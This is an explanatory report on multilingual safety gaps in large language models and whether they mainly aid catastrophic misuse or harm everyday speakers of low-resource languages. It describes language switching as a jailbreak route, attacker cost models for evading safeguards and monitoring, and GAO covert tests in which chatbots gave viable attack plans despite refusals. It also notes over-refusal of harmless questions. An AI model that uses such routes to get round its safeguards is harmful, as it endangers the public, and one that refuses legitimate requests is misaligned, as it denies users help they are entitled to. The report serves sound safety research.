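# Do multilingual safety gaps in AI models raise catastrophic misuse risk, or mainly harm everyday users?

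## The dispute and the terms it uses

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from large collections of text, much of it English, and can converse in dozens of languages. Their developers try to stop them from helping anyone make a nerve agent or break into a hospital's computers, and from contributing to many lesser harms, such as fraud or advice that could injure the person asking. These safeguards have often worked less well in languages other than English. The safety gap is the difference between how well a model's safeguards work in English and how well they work in another language.

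Some researchers treat the gap as a security flaw that could help someone kill a great many people. Others see it mainly as a failure to protect ordinary users, who are less safe because of the language they speak. In their view, an attacker capable of mass harm can simply write in English.

Most of the concern is about low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train models on, regardless of how many people speak them. Bengali has more than 200 million speakers, several times as many as Italian, but *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as low-resource, along with Swahili and Javanese.

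### The layers of protection

A commercial chatbot usually has several layers of safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this defence-in-depth, meaning that if one measure fails, others remain. Language can affect each layer differently, so a weakness in one layer does not necessarily make the whole system weak.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers show it examples of good answers, collect human ratings of its outputs, and adjust its parameters to make highly rated behaviour more likely. They also invent attacks and train the model to withstand them. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes safety training in languages other than English as rare and limited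 to a handful with plentiful text. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Protection in a language such as Swahili therefore depends heavily on how far behaviour learned in English carries over.

The refusal that models learn in English may not carry over well to other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines how models represent harmful requests internally. Within the same language, literal translations and culturally adapted versions of a request had similar representations, but both were only weakly linked to the patterns associated with safety in English. This evidence is correlational, so it is consistent with the idea that a request in another language fails to trigger the refusal learned in English, but it doesn't prove that this is why a model answers.

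A safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models on the market, describes safeguards that instead send many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model. Because a classifier is trained on its own data, it is not necessarily weak in the same languages as the model it screens. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) mentions one recent family of classifiers reported to cover 17 languages and another reported to cover 119, but their multilingual training data relies substantially on machine translation from English. A classifier trained that way may work in a language and still miss a harm that has no English counterpart. However, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review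 of 50 studies, describes work on toxic text in which translating into English and then classifying outperformed multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages.

All this makes test results hard to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether weaker performance outside English comes from the model, the classifiers or both, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. A researcher who tests only the model learns about its refusal training but not about the filters a customer would also encounter.

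Other measures act on people instead of messages. Providers watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. They may have time to do this for biological weapons. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, cites OpenAI's finding that a successful weapon would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions. Anthropic by default keeps conversations with its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Language matters here if the monitoring relies on the classifiers, because providers can't detect a pattern in messages that were never flagged. Payment details and the volume of requests give the same signal in any language. Some companies also refuse service to whole countries. These blocks apply by location, whatever language the customer speaks, so speakers of the national language who live abroad can still use the service.

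Finally, AI labs reserve some abilities for applicants whose identity and work they have checked, which is known as vetted access. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI has a tiered scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Because vetting concerns the person, the language they later use with the model should matter little. Language might matter when someone applies, if a legitimate laboratory whose paperwork is all in Vietnamese finds it harder to prove what it does, though this is conjecture.

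Most of this disappears with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can run the model without a provider, so the remaining safeguard is refusal training. Bengio and colleagues point out that malicious users can undo this training by training the model further.

### Rates, uplift and two kinds of harm

A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model give help that its safeguards should have withheld. Switching languages can be a jailbreak if someone does it for that purpose, but a person who asks in their native language and gets a dangerous answer has not jailbroken the model.

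Most studies report a harmful-response rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Researchers translate a list of such requests, give the model each version, and have people or another model judge the answers. A model could score zero by refusing everything, so the rate needs to be read alongside over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests.

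The compliance rate doesn't measure whether an answer would be useful. A model may comply with a request about a weapon but produce something vague, garbled or wrong. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means they have. In an uplift study, some participants work on a task with the model while others have, for instance, only the internet, and the researchers compare how far they get. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluations for weapons and advanced cyberattacks to measure uplift, not only whether the model followed its policy. The comparison has to account for the expertise, time and tools the person would have had anyway.

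Much of the dispute depends on the difference between the harmful-response rate and uplift. The rate can rise sharply without any uplift if the same material can be found with a single search. But even a small rise could matter a great deal if the few requests that get through concern the step at which would-be attackers usually fail.

In this report, catastrophic misuse means deliberately using AI to try to cause mass casualties or comparable large-scale damage. Everyday harm means harm to ordinary users or their communities from unsafe, wrong or withheld answers. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case of everyday harm in which a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people, though no one involved intended harm. Withholding an answer can also do damage, as when a model refuses a worried parent's question about poisons because it misclassifies the question as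 a threat.

### How the question arose

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, engaged with 79% of harmful test requests in low-resource languages, compared with less than 1% of the English originals.

The often-cited 79% is a combined rate for several low-resource languages, as Yong (2024) explains in a summary under the same title, but it is easy to misread as the rate for one. It assumes an attacker who can try each language in turn and needs only one to work. The most successful single language got through nearly half the time. Combining languages raises the rate quickly. If three languages each let through 40% of requests, independently of one another, the chance that a request gets through in at least one of them is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

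*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2024) distinguishes users who get unsafe answers by accident from those who seek them. In the accidental case, both ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. In the deliberate case, the requests also included instructions meant to defeat the safeguards, and the rate of unsafe output reached 81% for ChatGPT and 41% for GPT-4.

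The distinction between attackers and everyday users has held up better than the numbers, because the same model creates different risks with each group. An attacker can choose the language with the weakest protection, while a Bengali speaker asking about medicines gets whatever protection exists in Bengali.

Zhang and colleagues later tested 61 model configurations (models at particular settings), however, and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Which languages were more vulnerable depended largely on the model family.

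### The positions

Those who think multilingual safety gaps raise catastrophic risk start from the fact that attackers can choose which language to use. The Frontier Model Forum argues that threat actors do not all work in English and that a model's behaviour in English may not show how it behaves in other languages. It adds that some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages, so testing only in English may understate what a model can supply. Yong, Menghini and Bach argue that thin training data was once a problem mainly for speakers of the languages concerned, but that free translation tools now let anyone exploit it, which makes it a danger to every user. On this view, when thousands of lives could be lost, even a modest chance that the gap matters is enough reason to close it.

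Proponents of the fairness position focus on the people whom weaker safeguards affect. Yong puts the number of people who speak low-resource languages at nearly 1.2 billion. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* stresses that users with no hostile intent can get less protection just by asking in their own language. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to the research itself. In the conference papers they surveyed, English was studied nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language, and about half of the English-only papers never named the language they had studied. Proponents of this position doubt that the gaps add much catastrophic risk. They argue that someone with the skill to make a pathogen or bring down a power grid very probably reads English and will take the easiest way past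 the safeguards. If English already offers an easy way, stronger refusals in Javanese would help people in Java a lot but do little to protect anyone from a pandemic.

Many researchers hold both concerns. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which presents a method for producing safety training data in 44 languages, describes speakers of low-resource languages as the least protected users and their languages as an easy route to misuse. The dispute is over which concern should take priority when money and attention are limited.

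A middle view holds that the answer depends on the attacker, the model and the year. A trained microbiologist who publishes in English has little to gain from switching languages. A recruit to an armed group who reads only one language may have more to gain, but may also be too unskilled for the model's help to suffice. A product with classifiers and account monitoring has safeguards that a bare open-weight model lacks. The year matters because defenses and attacks both change. Bengio and colleagues list requests in low-resource languages among the known kinds of jailbreak, and note that many leading models now resist most of those methods, though new ones keep appearing. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit the middle view best, because a gap that reverses direction from one model family to another is hard to reconcile with any general claim that other languages are the weak point. However,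 their test requests measure refusal, not how much an answer would help an attacker.

The answer affects which part of a lab is responsible for the gap. If the gap contributes to catastrophic misuse, it falls under the lab's rules for the most severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers offensive cyber operations, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A serious gap could then delay a release. Testing for it would be slow and costly because it requires people who know both the weapons science and the language, and they must work under tight security. The tests would also have to include languages that few customers use, because an attacker can choose any of them.

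If the gap mainly harms everyday users, it is a problem of product quality and consumer protection. A lab would start with the languages its customers speak, have native speakers write the tests, publish most of the results, and worry about over-refusal as much as about dangerous answers. Much of this work remains to be done. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty had wide language support, but developers reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages for only five.

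Funders face the same choice, but with different alternatives for their money. A foundation concerned with catastrophic risk would have to weigh multilingual safeguards against projects such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and would want evidence of uplift before paying for training data in 40 languages. A foundation concerned with global health or digital inclusion could act on evidence of harm to everyday users alone. A funder who holds the middle view would first pay for measurements tied to particular attackers and current models, and would expect to fund them again when the models change.

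## The argument that attackers can simply use English

The view that safety gaps mainly harm everyday users depends on an argument about attackers: anyone able to kill thousands of people with a model's help can get that help in English. Papers on multilingual jailbreaks mostly argue for the opposite conclusion, so the argument is easier to find in pieces than in one place. Put together, it goes like this:

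1. Capable attackers read English, or can translate into and out of it.
2. Models are most capable in English, so the best help is available there.
3. Attackers can already get past the safeguards in English.
4. A language with weaker safeguards therefore gives them no new ability.

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* also treats translation as easy for attackers. The disagreement is about whether attackers have any reason to use it.

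In 2023 the reason to translate harmful requests seemed obvious, because GPT-4 refused nearly all of those made plainly in English. But Marx and Dunaiski point out in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) that translation worked about as often as more complex jailbreaks, which attackers could use in English.

Even if the argument's premises are all true, safety gaps in other languages could still raise the risk of misuse. Someone might need months of effort to get the help they want in English, but only a day in another language. The other language would give them no new ability, but it would make them much more likely to go through with the attempt.

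### The cheapest-route test

A safety gap adds to the risk of catastrophic misuse only if it lets an attacker get the help they want with less time, money and personal risk overall than their easiest alternative.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sketches how a developer could argue that its safeguards are adequate, defines a similar measure. Its "safeguard evasion cost" curve relates the time someone spends evading the safeguards to how many requests from a fixed set they get answered. A developer could draw one curve for each language and see in which languages an attacker gets more requests answered in the same time.

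Suppose that an attacker needs 10 hours to get the wanted help in English and 11 in another language. The attacker uses English, so the gap adds nothing, however bad the other language looks in a test of single requests. The developer then strengthens its English safeguards until getting the help in English takes 200 hours, but leaves the other language alone. The attacker now switches to the other language and saves 189 hours. In general, the time saved is the time needed in English minus the time needed in the other language, or zero if English is faster.

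How much 189 hours matters depends on how long would-be attackers will keep trying. *An Example Safety Case* models the time novices will spend on an attempt as a "willingness to pay" distribution. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Suppose that out of 1,000 would-be attackers, 400 would spend 10 hours, 390 would spend 11, and only 20 would spend 200. These numbers are also invented.

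| What the developer hardens | Hours in English | Hours in the other language | Attackers who get the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither language | 10 | 11 | 400 |
| Only the other language | 10 | 200 | 400 |
| Only English | 200 | 11 | 390 |
| Both | 200 | 200 | 20 |

Hardening either language alone stops almost no attackers. While English is easy to attack, hardening the other language stops none, as the "just use English" argument predicts. Once English is hard to attack, 370 of the 390 attackers who succeed do so because of the gap in the other language.

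*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker on a budget would spend to find a reusable jailbreak, with separate figures for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber requests. The imagined attacker tries candidate jailbreaks from a pool one at a time, so the cost depends on the price of each attempt, how many candidates work, and how different they are from one another. A model is cheaper to break if ten jailbreaks exploit ten independent weaknesses than if all ten exploit the same one. Likewise, adding Swahili prompts to the pool makes the attacker's search cheaper only if they work in cases where the English ones fail.

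### How hard English is

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, provided recent evidence on how hard it is to get past safeguards. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests that GAO investigators ran in the spring on the four most-used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After talking to experts, the investigators chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each.

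In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a consultant's commentary on the report, Brinsa (2026) writes that the testers posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They planned to stop after 24 working hours if a chatbot had produced nothing feasible.

In under 12 hours, each of the four chatbots produced information that GAO judged viable. The safeguards refused requests, removed material or suspended an account, but the investigators got around them with methods that GAO calls common. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One of the experts was a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The information wasn't new, according to GAO's public summary, but the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

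The summary doesn't give the language of the prompts, but it was very likely English. An American agency chose the chatbots by their popularity and, according to Brinsa, took its opening prompts from American research bodies and academic studies. (Those ready-made prompts failed on all four chatbots.) If the testers did write in English, switching languages could have saved them at most the 12 hours they spent.

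This is good evidence that English safeguards can be overcome, but only for these kinds of attack and for the products available last spring. The investigators tested each chatbot once. They may have been more skilled than the people they pretended to be, and GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. More importantly, the scenarios involved a homemade bomb and physical attacks on the grid, not pathogens or advanced hacking. Some developers have added further safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, so getting help with a pathogen in English could take far more than 12 hours. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test, ABC News reports.

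A low rate of harmful responses doesn't guarantee that a chatbot is hard to misuse. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policies, Brinsa reports. Yet GAO judged the information from every chatbot viable.

GAO's tests did not compare languages, but Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models, all since superseded, in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. In their first test, which used single requests, English had the lowest harmful-response rate in every model. That fits the familiar safety gap, but the rates were low in all five languages, and only one model exceeded 10% in any of them. The differences between languages in the overall share of harmful answers were small enough to be due to chance.

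They then tried conversations of several messages, and English went from the safest language to the least safe. Its harmful-response rate averaged 73%, compared with 46% to 69% for the other four languages. When human testers took over and adapted to the answers of three of the models, the rate reached 88% in English and 89% in Afrikaans, and was between 58% and 63% in the other languages. In this experiment, English worked about as well as any other language for a persistent attacker.

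However, the experiment favoured English. The conversations came from a collection of jailbreaks that had succeeded in English, and the researchers used only the 55 that machine translation handled best. The models also gave more irrelevant or nonsensical answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu, so the lower rates there probably reflect garbled requests more than stronger safeguards. Native speakers raised the rates in both languages by about 12 percentage points. Someone fluent in isiZulu may therefore find that route easier than an English speaker with a translation tool would.

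### Whether the help is as good in another language

Getting an answer is only part of an attacker's work, because if the answer is wrong, the attacker has to find the error or start again. Researchers at Berkeley re-examined a reported jailbreak of GPT-4 that used Scots Gaelic. According to daily.dev's summary of their work, *How to Evaluate Jailbreak Methods*, many reported jailbreaks were less effective than claimed, because methods that made a model less likely to refuse could also make it less capable.

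Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure that loss without judging dangerous answers. They made models refuse questions with known correct answers, mainly in mathematics and biology, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the results. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

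A 2024 model originally got about 45% of the hardest competition mathematics problems right. Translating the questions cut that by more than 40%, to below 27%. Some other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. An attacker who could use one of those in English would have little reason to translate.

The loss matters more in a project with many steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on a system of safety classifiers, includes a rough calculation in which attackers have a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps are independent, they get all ten answers only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Accuracy compounds in the same way. A model that is right 90% of the time gets ten steps right in about 35% of attempts, but if its accuracy drops by 40%, to 54%, it gets all ten right in only about 0.2%. Real attackers can check answers and try again, so these figures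 overstate the loss, but checking takes time and expertise.

This evidence that models are most capable in English is indirect and getting old. Attackers would lose much less accuracy by using Swahili with a newer model that handles it almost as well as English. They may also switch languages for different parts of an attack, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. Someone who works in English and switches only when the model refuses would lose accuracy only on those steps. And English may not be the best choice where the relevant technical knowledge exists mainly in another language.

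### What happens when English gets harder

The claim that English safeguards are easy to overcome is about current systems, and developers are trying to strengthen them. If they succeed only in English, attackers will have a reason to try other languages. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives some evidence that attackers seek out weak points. After paid testers spent thousands of hours trying to beat the system, its developers concluded that "attackers tend to target a system's weakest component". In that case, however, the weakest component was the way the contest scored answers, and testers exploited that rather than switching languages.

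Attackers can try one language after another, so once a model's safeguards are hard to bypass in English, its protection depends on the weakest language they can find. A model with strong average safety across 50 languages may still be easy to misuse in one of them.

But hardening English may also make other languages harder to attack. In the illustrative example, suppose the new safeguards partly carry over, so that the other language now takes 150 hours instead of 11. Switching languages then saves 50 hours rather than 189, and only attackers willing to spend between 150 and 200 hours benefit from the gap. A lab that knows only its English results can't tell how much its safeguards have carried over.

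Some ways of closing the gap could also hurt ordinary users. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) warns that some defences, such as telling the model to think in English, make it less useful in other languages. Bengali speakers would then have a less useful model because of a defence against attackers who chose Bengali only for its weak safeguards.

Safeguards in English may also stay easy to bypass. In a separate briefing on generative AI, GAO says that developers have more incentive to improve performance than to address security problems such as malicious use. If 10 hours in English is still enough, the "just use English" argument holds, but only because the main safeguards are still poor.

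### Attackers for whom English costs more

The argument so far assumes an attacker who works comfortably in English. An attacker who doesn't would also have to translate questions and answers to use it. If translation adds 8 hours to the 10 in the illustrative example, using English takes 18 hours, compared with 11 in the attacker's own language. The safety gap then saves the attacker 7 hours, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

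Translation tools add little work to a short exchange. A long technical one is harder, because a single mistranslated quantity can ruin a procedure and the reader may not notice. Threat reports and uplift studies are needed to establish whether people who don't know English are actually trying to cause mass harm with AI, and how much a model could help them.

Location can matter as well as language. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on access to biological materials, where an answer that seems low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help. A tester who judges a translated answer by conditions in California may miss that risk.

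Attackers also have to consider the risk of detection, which may be lower in another language if the provider's monitoring is weaker in it. Suppose that an attacker who loses an account has to start over, and that this happens in half of the attempts in English but only a tenth of those in another language. If an attempt takes 10 hours in English and 11 in the other language, the attacker would need an average of 20 hours to finish in English (10 ÷ 0.5) but only about 12 in the other language (11 ÷ 0.9). The other language's advantage would be larger for someone who fears arrest more than lost time.

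Monitoring in English may not be quick, though. According to Brinsa, one company suspended GAO's covert account only after the testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day, possibly by mistake. By then the investigators had their plans. Weak monitoring in another language helps an attacker little if monitoring in English is too late to stop them. A rare language might even draw attention, since a provider sees few long technical conversations in it, but this is conjecture. Data on how quickly providers suspend accounts in different languages would help settle the question.

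### Open-weight models as another route

An attacker who can download a capable model and train away its refusals doesn't need to get past a provider's safeguards in any language. This is one more route to include when working out which is fastest for the attacker. In the earlier example, English takes 200 hours and the other language 11. If the attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model in 15 hours, closing the language gap adds only 4 hours. If the open-weight model takes 5 hours, closing the gap adds no time, because that model is already the faster route.

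Attackers' ability to run downloadable models themselves may be the best reason to doubt that multilingual safeguards prevent catastrophes, because it would remain even if a provider made English very secure. But the model must be good enough for the task, and the attacker must have the hardware and skill to run it. Some developers also try to remove dangerous knowledge before releasing a model, and whether prompts in other languages can still retrieve that knowledge is a separate question.

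*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) adds that a provider's service can be useful even to someone who already has an unrestricted copy of the same model, because the provider may run it on much faster hardware or connect it to useful tools. It also notes that unrestricted models can complement better-protected commercial ones, so an attacker might use both. The multilingual safety gap therefore matters least for tasks that open-weight models already do well at low cost. It could still matter where a provider's model is much more capable or much faster, and its English safeguards are hard to bypass.

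## Measuring how much weaker safeguards are outside English

Switching languages saves an attacker time only if safeguards are weaker in the other language. Researchers disagree about how large the safety gaps are, and even about whether English is the safer language. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that more than a third of the model configurations they tested were least safe in English. In October, a study of 79 languages found that translation often turned safe answers into unsafe ones. Both results can be true, partly because the two studies calculated different rates.

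### Plain and conditional rates

The harmful-response rate is the share of all test requests in a language that get a harmful response. The simplest measure of the safety gap is another language's rate minus the English rate. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, uses this measure. One model's rate was 18% in English and 41% in Yoruba, a gap of 23 percentage points.

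A conditional rate includes only the requests that the model handled safely in English. Suppose researchers test 1,000 requests and the model handles 900 safely in English. If 270 of those 900 get an unsafe answer in translation, the conditional rate is 270 ÷ 900, or 30%.

The plain rate in the other language could be higher or lower than 30%, because it also depends on the 100 requests that were unsafe in English. If all 100 remain unsafe in translation, the plain rate is 37% (370 of 1,000). If all 100 become safe, it is 27%. The plain rate in English is 10%, so the gap is between 17 and 27 percentage points.

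The conditional rate matters most for an attacker who is refused in English and then tries a translation. The plain rate in Yoruba is the relevant measure for someone who only writes in Yoruba.

Conditional rates can also suggest a gap where none exists, because models often answer the same request differently on different tries. For example, a model that gives unsafe answers at random, 20% of the time, to every request in every language has no safety gap. But if researchers translate only the requests it answered safely in English, 20% will get unsafe answers. Repeating those requests in English would produce the same rate. A conditional rate is therefore much more informative alongside the result of a second English run.

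### Translations that change the request

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of requests from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, and had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali check 945 of its translations. The speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, so 11% were faulty, although native translators were supposed to have produced the set. In one Bengali request, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Explaining how to warm up a car doesn't help anyone steal one, yet this request produced one of the largest apparent safety gaps in the study.

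Bad translation can also hide a gap, as it probably did for isiXhosa and isiZulu in the tests by Marx and Dunaiski.

One remedy is to check each translation before using it. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), researchers translated 296 harmful requests and had two AI models compare the Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili versions with the English. A translation passed only if it kept the requested action, the target, the constraints and the level of detail. For lower-resource languages, a third model also rejected any translation that only partly preserved the meaning or the harmful intent. The researchers could then compare English with Igbo and Swahili using only requests that had passed. However, the AI models doing the checking may miss errors in the languages they handle least well.

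Even a correct translation may not be what a local speaker would write. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares translated requests with localised ones for four leading open-weight models in eight example languages. Localising made attacks on one model more successful in all eight languages, but attacks on the other three less successful in most. A study that used only literal translations could therefore overstate the danger from native speakers for one model and understate it for another.

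### Answers that make no sense

A model that barely understands a language may produce nonsense, change the subject or answer a different question. The measured gap then depends on how researchers label those answers. The model looks dangerous if they count everything except a refusal as unsafe, and well protected if they count only harmful help as unsafe.

*TukaBench* (2026), a set of tests for African languages, puts such answers in a separate category called deflection. When researchers switched from English to African languages, deflection rose sharply and refusals fell. Harmful answers increased for some models but stayed level or fell for others. Measuring only refusals would have shown a much larger loss of safety than counting harmful answers. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) likewise cautions that a model that refuses less often has not necessarily given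 harmful help.

In the Yoruba study, one model's harmful-response rate was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, which the researchers attributed to its failure to understand the requests. The model scored only 0.28 for comprehension in Yoruba. Its apparent safety could disappear if a later version learned the language without better safety training.

### Automated judges

Large studies rely on AI models to label answers because few research teams could read hundreds of thousands of answers in dozens of languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results of a joint test that shows how this labeling can fail. Singapore's AI safety institute led the test, with safety institutes and other government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK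 taking part.

The institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages, producing over 6,000 translations. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, and some were harmless. The institutes gave the translated prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and used a third model to judge the answers. People at the institutes then reviewed the judge's labels in each language.

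The results are older than the 2026 date suggests, since the Frontier Model Forum links to a copy that Singapore's institute appears to have posted in June 2025. Newer models have superseded both models tested. For example, by October 2026 researchers were using Gemma 4 in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026).

The human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. Other languages tended to score slightly below English, but all stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English result. Privacy was an exception, with English scoring about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

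In these figures, an acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, so an unacceptable one wasn't necessarily harmful. Some of the lag may therefore reflect poor command of the language. Reviewers found more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Disagreement ranged from 6.7% to 8.9% in Korean, French and Farsi, and was at most 5% in the other four languages, which included English and Kiswahili. So a judge can do badly in a language with plenty of text, such as Japanese, and fairly well in one with much less, such as Kiswahili.

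In Japanese, the automated judge's disagreement with people was larger than the gap the institutes were trying to measure. The errors didn't all cancel out. In the most common one, a model gave a warning but then supplied the harmful material, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. Such errors make safeguards look stronger than they are.

Some judgements also depended on local law and culture. The Canadian team translated prompts for a Hong Kong audience but assessed the answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so an answer that seemed to help with a violation was legal there.

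The human labels had weaknesses too. Most languages had few reviewers, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The reported results also come from a single run per language.

More recent judges may be better. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2, which agreed with each of two human evaluators on 93% to 97% of 300 answers when labelling them safe or unsafe. However, that was only 30 answers per language, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for most languages other than English. Replacing GPT-5.2 with a Claude model also raised one chatbot's overall unsafe rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. Unless the stricter judge is equally strict in every language, switching judges could create or hide a gap of several points between languages.

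Automated judges may also be least reliable on harmful answers, which matter most. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* checked 185 answers and found that the automated judge agreed less with people on unsafe labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a study of 28 languages in which AI judges had difficulty with subtle harms that depend on context, such as microaggressions. A random sample of answers may not reveal the problem, because most of them will be obvious refusals.

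### Separating the causes of a gap

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the model, the request and the language. They gave 315 requests, each in ten languages, to 61 model configurations and repeated each one ten times, producing about 1.9 million answers. The configurations came from 16 models in five families, most of them tested at four levels of randomness. None of these models is now its developer's most capable, and most were small, cheap versions even when new.

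The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together, so that someone who sat a harder exam can be compared fairly with someone who sat an easier one. Here the model is the student, the request is the question, and a safe answer is the correct one. The method estimates four main quantities:

- **Robustness (θ):** how reliably the model gives safe answers in general.
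- **Request difficulty (β):** how hard it is for models to handle the request safely in English.
- **Language difficulty (γ):** how much harder it is to handle requests safely in a particular language.
- **Request-specific gap (τ):** how much harder one request is in one language than the other three quantities would predict.

Leaving out adjustments for individual requests and for how each model performs in each language, the chance of a safe answer is:

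P(safe) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β − γ − τ))

As an invented example, suppose robustness is 2 and request difficulty is 1. In English, where language difficulty and the request-specific gap are zero by definition, the chance of a safe answer is 73%. A language difficulty of 0.3 lowers it to 67%, a modest general weakness. Adding a request-specific gap of 2.7 lowers it to 12%. Most of the drop is specific to this request in this language, and might come from a bad translation or a concept that the model handles badly there. A developer who saw only the 12% might wrongly blame the model's training in that language.

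Request-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the least text. The researchers used 40 requests as a reference because models handled them similarly across languages. Of the remaining requests, 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's general difficulty, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models' answers also varied more in low-resource languages when requests were repeated, so a single run is less reliable there.

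Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, although severe mistranslations appeared among the most extreme cases. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfect translations with unusually large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One request, for example, mentioned a US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Thirty cases are too few to show how often such mismatches cause a gap.

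English had the highest unsafe rate of all ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations. These results weren't independent, because the same model tends to behave similarly at different settings. When the researchers counted each model once, English was worst for six of 16. One developer's model family accounted for 16 of the 22 configurations, and four more were versions of a model whose overall unsafe rate was only about 3%.

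In the family that accounted for most of the reversals, safeguards were weaker in English on these requests, with an unsafe rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Poor comprehension of Bengali doesn't explain the gap. The researchers checked answers in English and the three low-resource languages for signs of incomprehension and found them in just 2.2%. Removing those answers changed the unsafe rates by less than one point.

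The same family also made English the least safe language on average across all configurations, even though some other families did worse in low-resource languages. The average alone is therefore misleading about those families.

The reversal also appeared with a second set of requests, in 22 of 53 configurations, but not in all the same ones. Eight from the family with most of the reversals no longer showed it, and eight from another developer newly did. The direction of a model's gap can therefore depend on which requests researchers choose. Some of the "unsafe" answers may also have been reasonable, because GPT-5.2 classed 45 of the 315 MultiJail requests as harmless or mostly harmless when it rated their English wording.

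### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Its mean "bypass rates", calculated only on requests that the models had handled safely in English, ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

Migone is vice-president of research at Welo Data (2026), which sells multilingual training data and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to be an earlier account of the same research. It describes more than 210,000 answers, or roughly 270 requests per model in each language. The company used commercial machine translation, with human checks on samples, and an automated judge that it says agreed closely with human experts.

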